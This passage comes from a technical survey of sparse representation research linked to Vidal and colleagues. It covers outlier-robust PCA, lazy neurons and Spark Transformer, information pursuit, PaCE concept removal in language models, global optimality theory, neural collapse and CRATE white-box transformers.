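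Tsakiris and Vidal kept the sum of absolute values from sparse subspace clustering, but used it to make the list of distances sparse, since most points should lie exactly on the subspace. Vidal's thesis method had also identified each subspace by a perpendicular direction. The drawback of the new approach is that its optimization problem isn't convex, because b must stay on a sphere. *Dual Principal Component Pursuit* (2018), a later paper with the same main title, gave a faster algorithm and a statistical analysis in which the number of outliers could grow as the square of the number of genuine points.

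Tsakiris's later paper with Yao and Peng, *Unlabeled Principal Component Analysis and Matrix Completion* (2021), builds on this by treating the shuffled columns of a table as outliers. If enough columns are intact, outlier-resistant PCA can find the subspace they lie in. A second step then looks for an order of each shuffled column's entries that puts the column in that subspace. For example, if the intact columns are multiples of (1, 2, 3), a column reading (6, 3, 9) must originally have been (3, 6, 9), because no other order is a multiple of (1, 2, 3). The algebra used to prove when the answer is unique was new, but the first step is the same kind of problem that Tsakiris had studied with Vidal.

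### You: sparse activations for speed

At Google, You turned to sparsity that arises without being deliberately imposed. Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, contain feed-forward layers whose output is a sum of fixed vectors, one per neuron, weighted by the neurons' activations. If most activations are zero, the output has the form of a sparse representation.

Li, You and colleagues (2022), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, found this in trained models. On average, 3.0% of the activations were nonzero in T5-Base, a language model, and 6.3% in ViT-B16, an image model. Before training, about 50% are nonzero. In the layer they examined most closely, about 93.5% of the neurons were active less than a tenth of the time, but every neuron was active for some inputs, so the zeros weren't due to dead neurons.

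Li and colleagues tested whether sparse activations depend on meaningful data, as they would if each input activated only the few neurons that stand for its contents. They trained the image model with random labels, and separately on images of random pixels. In both cases fewer than 10% of the activations in every layer were nonzero. When they combined random images with random labels and never repeated an example, the share in some middle layers rose to between 10% and 20%, still far below 50%. They suggest that training itself causes the sparsity. For a simplified network, they proved that reducing a positive activation at the start of training lowers the error on average, because the random vector it multiplies contributes mostly noise.

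A network can therefore have sparse activations without any meaningful categories for its neurons to represent, so sparsity does not guarantee interpretability. Li and colleagues mention interpretability only as a possible direction, citing earlier work in which forcing activations to be sparser made a larger share of neurons interpretable.

You's own follow-up was about efficiency. Newer models had replaced the simple activation function that produces exact zeros, and with it they had lost most of the sparsity. You, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Spark Transformer*, restored it by design. Each feed-forward layer uses part of its input to score all the neurons cheaply, keeps the highest scores, and does the rest of the calculation only for those neurons. Sorting the scores exactly can make training up to ten times slower, so the layer estimates a cut-off from their average and spread:

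cut-off = mean + Q(1 − k/d) × standard deviation

k is the number of neurons to keep out of d, and Q gives the corresponding point on a bell curve. Keeping 8% of the neurons puts the cut-off about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. The layer then needs roughly 1.24 units of arithmetic, compared with 4 for a standard layer.

The full model also limits attention, the mechanism by which a token (a word or piece of a word) draws on earlier ones, to 256 tokens. It needs 2.5 times fewer operations than Gemma 2, the Google model whose training recipe it follows, and scores nearly as well. The speedup is smaller. On an ordinary processor, the model reads a 4,096-token prompt 1.86 times as fast as Gemma 2 and generates text up to 1.79 times as fast. On a graphics chip, it generates text up to 1.40 times as fast. Google's Gemma 3n uses the same method of choosing neurons. *Announcing Gemma 3n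 preview* presents it as a mobile-first model that shares its architecture with the next Gemini Nano, the model behind AI features in Google's apps and on its devices.

This work has a modest documented link to Vidal. Li and colleagues thank Vidal and Sulam for discussions, and they cite Vidal's textbook on subspaces and Sulam's work on networks as layers of sparse coding. But the sparsity they found came from ordinary training, without the explicit penalty on weights that You had used in subspace clustering.

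### Matching pursuit as a way of asking questions

Sparsity returned to interpretability through orthogonal matching pursuit, a 1993 algorithm that builds a sparse representation one atom at a time. It picks the atom most correlated with the vector, finds the best weights for all the atoms chosen so far, subtracts their weighted sum from the vector, and repeats with what is left, called the residual. Vidal had already used it with You and Robinson in 2016 to speed up subspace clustering.

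Like orthogonal matching pursuit, information pursuit is greedy, and each step depends on what the earlier ones left unexplained. In 2023 Chattopadhyay, Pilgrim and Vidal showed in *Information Maximization Perspective of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit with Applications to Explainable AI* that the resemblance is almost exact. They took a random vector Z with independent, normally distributed entries and made x · Z the quantity to predict. Each atom d becomes the query "what is d · Z?". They did not treat the vector x itself as random because the first query would then be the same for every x.

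For such quantities, the information that one gives about the other depends only on the angle θ between d and x:

I = −½ ln(1 − cos² θ)

The best first query is therefore the atom most closely aligned with x, in either direction. Once some answers are known, only the parts of d and x perpendicular to the chosen atoms remain uncertain, and the formula applies to those parts. Information pursuit then picks the atom whose perpendicular part is best aligned with the residual, which is the perpendicular part of x.

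Matching pursuit does almost the same, but doesn't rescale the remaining part of each atom. Suppose x = (3, 1) and the atoms are a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (1, 1). Both methods first scale c to length 1, then choose a, which leaves a residual of (0, 1). Matching pursuit next chooses b, whose correlation with the residual is 1, against 0.71 for c. Information pursuit scores b and c equally, because either one completes x exactly, as 3a + b or 2a + c. In simulations with random dictionaries, the two methods recovered the correct atoms about equally often. Chattopadhyay and colleagues note that information pursuit's rule is the same as an existing algorithm, orthogonal least squares. Their contribution was to derive it from information theory and use it for explanation.

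They used CLIP for this, a model that represents pictures and phrases as vectors in the same space. The atoms are phrases, the picture is x, and a linear classifier predicts the label from the few weights. Choosing ten phrases for each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures took about six hours, while training variational information pursuit took about four days. Their method was also more accurate than variational information pursuit on most of their five image collections when the explanations were the same length.

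The drawback is that the phrases describe the picture without regard to the label. In the explanation for one picture of an aircraft carrier, the phrase "originated in Sussex, England" got a large weight, although the classifier almost ignored it. *Enhancing Performance of Explainable AI Models with Constrained Concept Refinement* (2025) builds on the same link to replace mutual information with a simple projection.

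### Removing concepts from a language model

Researchers can also use a dictionary of named concepts to change what a model does. In *PaCE*, Luo, Ding and colleagues (2024) built such a dictionary for a language model's activations, the vectors that pass from one layer to the next. They took the 40,000 most frequent words in a standard collection of English, had GPT-4 write about 30 sentences for each, and used the activations from those sentences to find a direction for each word. For a given task, such as avoiding harmful answers, GPT-4 also marked each concept as benign or undesirable.

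When the model runs, PaCE writes each activation as a sparse combination of concepts, sets the weights of the undesirable concepts to zero, and recombines the rest. It also adds back the part of the activation not captured by the dictionary, which may carry information such as grammar.

The decomposition matters because concepts overlap. Let "red" be (1, 0) and "apple" be (0.6, 0.8), so that "red apple" is (1.6, 0.8). A common way to remove "red" is to delete everything along its direction, but this leaves (0, 0.8), which is missing part of "apple". Writing the vector as 1 × red + 1 × apple and then dropping "red" leaves (0.6, 0.8), the full vector for "apple".

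Luo and colleagues tested PaCE on prompts that had gotten two Llama 2 chat models, now several generations old, to give harmful answers. Of the methods compared, PaCE had the best safety scores in all nine categories of harm on the 13-billion-parameter model and in six on the 7-billion-parameter model. With PaCE, the larger model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 54.9% to 54.1%, while the smaller model's fell from 43.4% to 37.1%. PaCE also made the smaller model take about three times as long per token.

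These results don't isolate the benefit of sparse coding. PaCE removed 50 concepts, while the rival methods that edit activations removed only one, "harmful", on the grounds that removing many without a decomposition would damage the model. In a test that added PaCE's components one by one, decomposition over 10,000 concepts raised the safety score from 50.2% to 57.6%. Removing the top 50 concepts produced the largest gain, from 65.1% to 76.5%.

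PaCE computes its sparse weights with You's 2016 algorithm for subspace clustering, using concepts in place of data points. Luo and colleagues also tried matching pursuit, which was nine times faster with 50 concepts but less safe, with a safety score of 63.1% compared with 72.0%.

### Concepts in a hierarchy

A flat dictionary can give explanations that make no sense together, such as "animal" and "vehicle" for one cat. Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, arranged the concepts in a tree and made each atom the difference between a concept and its parent. A cat is then

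animal + (mammal − animal) + (cat − mammal)

The intermediate terms cancel, leaving "cat". Without the differences, the sparsest explanation of a cat would be the single atom "cat", which explains nothing. The search starts at the top and considers only the children of the concept it has reached. It keeps several candidate paths open, so one early mistake doesn't necessarily make the rest wrong.

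On three image collections, Nguyen and colleagues' method recovered the correct concepts more often than the other interpretable methods and classified pictures about as accurately. It classified them more accurately when there were only a few training pictures per class. But Nguyen and colleagues count a concept as correct if it lies on the path to the true class in the tree, which favours a method that can only follow such paths. Their method also beat a simpler one that descends the same tree, which is better evidence. The meaning of the atoms is less certain. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that "polar bear" minus "bear" might stand for white fur, but they compute this difference from averages of pictures, so it could equally include snow.

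### Do sparse autoencoders owe anything to this work?

Sparse autoencoders are a popular tool for interpreting language models, and they look much like PaCE. A small network turns an activation x into a list of mostly zero weights z, and a dictionary D turns z back into an approximation of x. A common form of training minimises

‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

PaCE's objective has the same two parts, plus a term for the squared weights. PaCE builds its dictionary by starting with words and finding a direction for each, whereas an autoencoder learns its directions from the activations, and somebody then has to work out what they mean.

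The use of sparse autoencoders on language models could not have come from PaCE, because Cunningham and colleagues and a team at Anthropic had already applied them in 2023. Sparse subspace clustering is old enough to have been a source, but it uses the data points as its dictionary rather than learning one. Learned dictionaries are older and have a different origin. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field learned one from photographs of nature, and its atoms resembled the patterns to which cells in the visual cortex respond. Olshausen also co-wrote a 2021 paper that applied dictionary learning to transformers. This history suggests that the autoencoders and the methods from Vidal's circle share earlier sources, and there is no sign that his circle influenced the autoencoders.

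The same holds for matching pursuit. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) uses it to extract sparse representations with a hierarchical structure, and cites the 1993 algorithm. Nguyen and colleagues published their hierarchical method eight months later, and they cite this paper along with both of the 2023 autoencoder papers. But they credit their search procedure to tree-based versions of matching pursuit that signal-processing researchers published in 2006.

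## Proving when training has found the best solution: Haeffele and later theory

A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary and weights together, so it has to fit a product of two unknowns. Training that follows the loss downhill can therefore stop at a solution that isn't the best. Haeffele and Vidal worked out conditions under which one can prove that training has found the best solution.

### A product of two numbers

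The smallest example has two unknowns:

f(u, v) = ½(3 − uv)² + ½(u² + v²)

The first term pushes the product towards 3. The second is a regulariser, a penalty that keeps the factors small. The function equals 2.5 at (√2, √2) and at (−√2, −√2) but 4.5 halfway between them, at (0, 0), so it isn't convex.

Haeffele and Vidal (2015), in *Global Optimality in Tensor Factorization, Deep Learning, and Beyond*, compare problems of this kind with a convex problem in the product alone. Among all pairs with the product x, the smallest possible value of ½(u² + v²) is |x|, which occurs when u and v are equally large. So f(u, v) can never be lower than

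F(x) = ½(3 − x)² + |x|, where x = uv

This function is convex, and its minimum is 2.5, at x = 2. Since u = v = √2 gives f the same value, no other pair can give a lower one. In larger problems the counterpart of |x| is usually too hard to compute, so Haeffele and Vidal use the convex problem only in their proofs and train on the original one.

The surface of f is also level at u = v = 0, but this point is a saddle. Checking whether |3 − uv| ≤ 1 distinguishes it from a global minimum without exploring the surface. The left side is how fast the fit improves as the product changes, and the right side is how fast the regulariser's penalty grows with that change. At u = v = √2 the left side is 1, which certifies a global minimum. At u = v = 0 it is 3, so the test fails.

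The size of the failure also limits how far the current value can be from the best one. In 2017, Haeffele and colleagues proved a bound on this gap, which here equals 2 × (3 − 1) − ½ × 2² = 2. The first 2 is the regulariser's value at the optimum, and the subtracted term comes from the curvature of the error. The true gap is also 2 (4.5 − 2.5), though in general the bound can be larger than the gap.

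### The theorem

The general problem adds up r components, each with its own parameters Xᵢ:

minimise ℓ(φ(X₁) + … + φ(Xᵣ)) + λ[g(X₁) + … + g(Xᵣ)]

Here φ turns a component's parameters into its share of the output, g is the regulariser, and ℓ is a convex, differentiable measure of error. Both φ and g must be positively homogeneous of the same degree p, so multiplying all a component's parameters by any α ≥ 0 multiplies each function by αᵖ. In the example, p is 2 because doubling u and v quadruples both uv and ½(u² + v²). A further condition prevents rescaling from making the penalty vanish while the output stays the same.

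Under these assumptions, Haeffele and Vidal proved that any local minimum in which one component is entirely zero is a global minimum. If one gives the zero component tiny parameters of any kind, the improvement in fit and the increase in regularisation shrink at the same rate because the degrees match, so one can compare them directly. At a local minimum the total cannot fall, so no possible component improves the fit by more than it increases the regularisation. This is the certificate from the example, and it shows that the convex problem has reached its minimum too.

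Such a point is always reachable if the number of components, r, is larger than the number of entries in the output. From any starting point, a path that never goes uphill then leads to a global minimum. The outputs of so many components must be linearly dependent, so one can scale some components up and others down, without changing the objective, until one component is zero. For 1,000 training examples with ten outputs each, this takes more than 10,000 components in the worst case, though some problems need far fewer. One can also start with few components and add a zero component whenever training gets stuck.

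The matching degrees are essential. With three factors and the usual squared penalty, the objective becomes

½(3 − uvw)² + ½(u² + v² + w²)

The product now has degree 3 and the penalty degree 2. Near zero, the product is much smaller than the penalty, so u = v = w = 0 is a local minimum, where the objective is 4.5. But at u = v = w = 1.3, the objective is only about 2.86. If the penalty has the higher degree instead, it often fails to limit the number of components, because splitting a component into smaller copies lowers the penalty.

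Haeffele and colleagues tested the matrix version on simulated recordings of brain activity, where the task was to recover the shapes and firing times of 19 regions from very noisy images. Two very different starting points led to objective values that differed by about 0.004%.

### From factors to networks

Many neural networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The ReLU is positively homogeneous, so the theorem applies to a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, where each hidden neuron and its weights form one component. Haeffele and Vidal suggested that this property might partly explain why ReLU networks train better than those with older activation functions, but they did not test the idea.

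A component can also be a deep network, but the whole model must then consist of many such subnetworks running in parallel, with their outputs added together. An ordinary deep network counts as a single component, so testing it for global optimality would require checking whether adding a second network beside it could help. Haeffele and Vidal call this a significant limitation.

The theorem also concerns local minima, while gradient descent is generally guaranteed only to reach a point where the gradient is zero, which may be a saddle point. How hard the certificate is to check depends on the regulariser. For one common choice, it requires only the largest singular value of a matrix, but for another it is NP-hard. The theorem gives no limit on training time, because a path along which the objective never increases may still be very long.

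### Performance on new data

A global minimum of the training error could still be a poor model of anything outside the training set. Tadipatri, Agterberg and colleagues (2024), in *A Convex Relaxation Approach to Generalization Analysis for Parallel Positively Homogeneous Networks*, a paper that Haeffele and Vidal co-wrote, used the same convex problem to bound the gap between training error and expected error on new data. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound has the form

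gap ≲ (excess in the certificate) + √(number of parameters / number of examples)

The first term is zero at a global minimum. The second becomes small only when there are many more examples than parameters. For a network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, that means many more than 79,400 examples. This improves on an earlier convex analysis, which needed a number of examples that grew with the square of the network's width, and it matches the best known result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. However, the bound gives little assurance when a network has far more parameters than examples, as modern networks often do.

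Tadipatri and colleagues also applied their bound to a single attention layer. The number of examples needed did not depend on the number of tokens, which they think may help explain why transformers can handle long inputs. But their input was random noise and the correct output followed a simple formula, so the setting was very different from real language. The general bound also assumes that the network's sensitivity to its input doesn't grow with its width, an assumption they checked only in simulations.

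### An objective with a useless optimum

Finding the global minimum helps only if the objective is the right one. *A Critique of Self-Expressive Deep Subspace Clustering* (Haeffele, You and Vidal, 2020) examines a popular attempt to extend sparse subspace clustering to data on curved surfaces. A neural network, the encoder, maps the data to new vectors that should lie near flat subspaces. Training adjusts the encoder and the weights of the sparse representations together, while a second network, the decoder, is trained to reconstruct the original data.

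Homogeneity is a problem here because one can shrink the encoder's output and enlarge the decoder's weights to compensate, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged but makes the clustering penalty arbitrarily small. Training then has no optimum to reach, and the clustering term hardly affects how the points are arranged.

Fixing the overall size of the encoded data removes this loophole but leaves a worse one. When the new vectors must reproduce each other exactly, the best solution puts all but two points at zero and makes those two equal or opposite. The zero points need no weights, and each of the other two needs only a weight of 1 or −1 on the other. If every point must instead have the same length, each has to coincide with another point or the negative of one, but the number of groups is arbitrary. In an experiment with 100 points on two parabolas, the trained network came close to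 the two-point solution.

Published results had still looked good. Haeffele and colleagues reran the original experiments and found that much of the success came from a separate step that cleaned up the weights before clustering. The table shows the share of images assigned to the right group.

| Method | 38 people, with clean-up | 38 people, without | 100 objects, with clean-up | 100 objects, without |
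|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering the raw images | 94.40% | 68.71% | 66.47% | 47.51% |
| Encoder trained only to reconstruct | 97.12% | 71.96% | 68.26% | 44.84% |
| Full deep subspace clustering | 96.79% | 59.09% | 64.96% | 45.67% |

On a third dataset, also of faces, the full method with clean-up outperformed the reconstruction-only encoder by less than a percentage point. *Exploring a Principled Framework for Deep Subspace Clustering* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about collapse and proposes a different objective to avoid it.

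### Neural collapse

Another kind of collapse, called neural collapse, helps classification. Late in training, the features that many image classifiers compute in their last hidden layer shrink to one point per class, and these points spread as evenly as possible around their average. Three classes form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron. The weights of the final layer line up with the same points.

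In *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021), Zhu, Ding, You, Sulam and colleagues asked why training leads to neural collapse. They ignored the rest of the network and treated the last-layer features as free variables, reasoning that a large enough network can produce almost any features. The scores are then a product of classifier weights and features, so training is again a factorisation problem. For a standard classification loss with a squared penalty, they proved that every global minimum shows neural collapse and that every other point with zero gradient is a saddle with a direction leading down. Any method that escapes such saddles will therefore reach a collapsed solution.

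This result describes the whole surface, whereas results about local minima with a zero component describe only some of its points, a limitation Zhu and colleagues raise when discussing earlier work. They also used their finding to save memory. Since the classifier's final shape is known, they could fix it before training and use only as many features as there are classes. In a standard image network, this cut memory use by more than 20% without reducing accuracy.

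Because this simplification treats the features as free variables, the problem no longer depends on the training images. Random labels would give the same optimum, so the theorem cannot show that a collapsed network has learned anything useful about new images.

*Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (Min, Zhu and Vidal, 2025) includes the data in its analysis of a network with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent with infinitely small steps and very small starting weights. While the weights are still tiny, the neurons turn towards the data of particular classes, which makes the features of different classes perpendicular. Later, training widens the margin between classes and the features of each class collapse, even without a penalty on the weights.

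The collapse is less complete than with free features. The features of all examples in a class end up pointing in one direction, but their lengths can differ. The class directions are perpendicular instead of spread as widely as possible, because a ReLU's output is never negative. The proof requires any two examples of the same class to have a positive inner product and any two of different classes to have a negative one. Raw photographs can't satisfy this because their pixel values are never negative, although one could subtract an average first. Min and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong but found that simple real data roughly satisfy it and behave as predicted.

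### White-box transformers

In all this work, researchers start with a network and study what its objective leads to. Yi Ma's group at Berkeley instead chose an objective first and derived the network from it. Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), including Haeffele, did this for the transformer in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* and called their design CRATE.

Their objective uses the coding rate, an estimate of how many bits per token it takes, on average, to store N token vectors of dimension d with an error of about ε:

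R(Z) = ½ log₂ det(I + (d/Nε²) ZᵀZ)

Two perpendicular tokens of length 1 in the plane, with ε = 1, have a coding rate of 1 bit. If both tokens are the same vector, the rate is 0.79 bits, so tokens that are closer together take fewer bits to store. *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (2026) traces the idea to subspace clustering, and to a 2007 method by Ma and others that sorted data into groups to minimise their total coding length.

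Sparse rate reduction combines three aims in one formula:

maximise R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z; U) − λ × (number of nonzero entries in Z)

Rᶜ is the sum of the tokens' coding rates after they are projected onto each of several learned subspaces U. The tokens should be spread out overall but compact within each subspace, and each token should have few nonzero entries.

Each layer of CRATE takes two steps towards this goal. The attention step is meant to reduce Rᶜ by pulling related tokens together within each subspace. Its formula resembles ordinary attention, except that a single matrix replaces the usual three. The second step, which replaces the feed-forward layer, compares the tokens with a learned dictionary, subtracts a threshold and sets negative values to zero, as iterative methods for computing sparse representations do. Ordinary training sets the subspaces and dictionaries.

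Yu and colleagues report that CRATE's performance is very close to that of the Vision Transformer (ViT), a standard image model. *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers* (2023) reports that CRATE also learned to separate objects from their background, although it was trained with only class labels. Matching the best self-supervised methods, which train without labels, remained a goal for future work.

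*Token Statistics Transformer* (2024) changes attention more radically. Ordinary attention compares every pair of tokens, so doubling the length of the input quadruples the computation. The paper starts from a reformulated coding-rate objective and derives a layer that makes no pairwise comparisons. This layer measures how much the tokens vary in each direction and shrinks them most in the directions where they vary least. Its computation grows only in proportion to the number of tokens, and its reported performance on images, text and long sequences is competitive with that of ordinary transformers.

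The derivations leave many design choices open. *Attention-Only Transformers via Unrolled Subspace Denoising* (2025) builds its layers from steps of a denoising algorithm, and *Attention-Only White-Box Transformer via LeJEPA-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining* (2026) uses another optimisation method. Both produce models with no feed-forward layers. So a derivation can explain why a design makes sense, but it doesn't show that a transformer had to look that way.

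### Do the layers do what they were designed to do?

Yu and colleagues state that trained CRATE models compress and sparsify their tokens. Hu, Zou and Xu (2024) tested this independently in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models* and found a flaw in the derivation of the attention step.

Rᶜ is a sum of logarithms of numbers μ ≥ 1, which measure how far the tokens spread within a subspace. Near μ = 1, the logarithm is approximately (μ − 1) − ½(μ − 1)². The attention step uses only the second term's slope. At μ = 1.5, the logarithm has a slope of 0.67 and the two terms together have a slope of 0.5, so moving downhill on either reduces μ. But the second term alone has a slope of −0.5, so moving downhill on it increases μ. In a simplified model with 12 attention steps and no sparsifying steps, Hu and colleagues found that every step increased the coding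 rate it was supposed to reduce.

The complete model did better. Before training, the overall measure improved through roughly the first nine layers and then got worse. Hu and colleagues suspect that the sparsifying step makes up for the faulty attention step. Training made the measure worse at almost every layer, perhaps because too much compression discards information needed for the task. These tests used small models and images.

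The training result does not directly contradict Yu and colleagues, because training can worsen the measure at every layer while the measure still improves from one layer to the next. But the flaw in the attention step remains. Hu and colleagues still found the objective useful, because models that scored better on it tended to generalise better and adding it to the training loss improved accuracy.

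Even a perfect derivation would explain only the form of a layer. Yu and colleagues call their networks "mathematically fully interpretable", but the networks learn their subspaces and dictionaries in training, and you can't tell from the formula whether a given subspace represents fur, sky or nothing that a person would recognise. Finding out takes the same kind of experiment as with any other network. *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024), for example, scores how interpretable the neurons are in CRATE and in GPT-2, an ordinary language model. CRATE's activations looked denser than GPT-2's, although CRATE is the model designed for sparsity. The paper attributes this to comparing CRATE's token representations with the hidden neurons of GPT-2's feed-forward layer. GPT-2's own token representations are not sparse at all.
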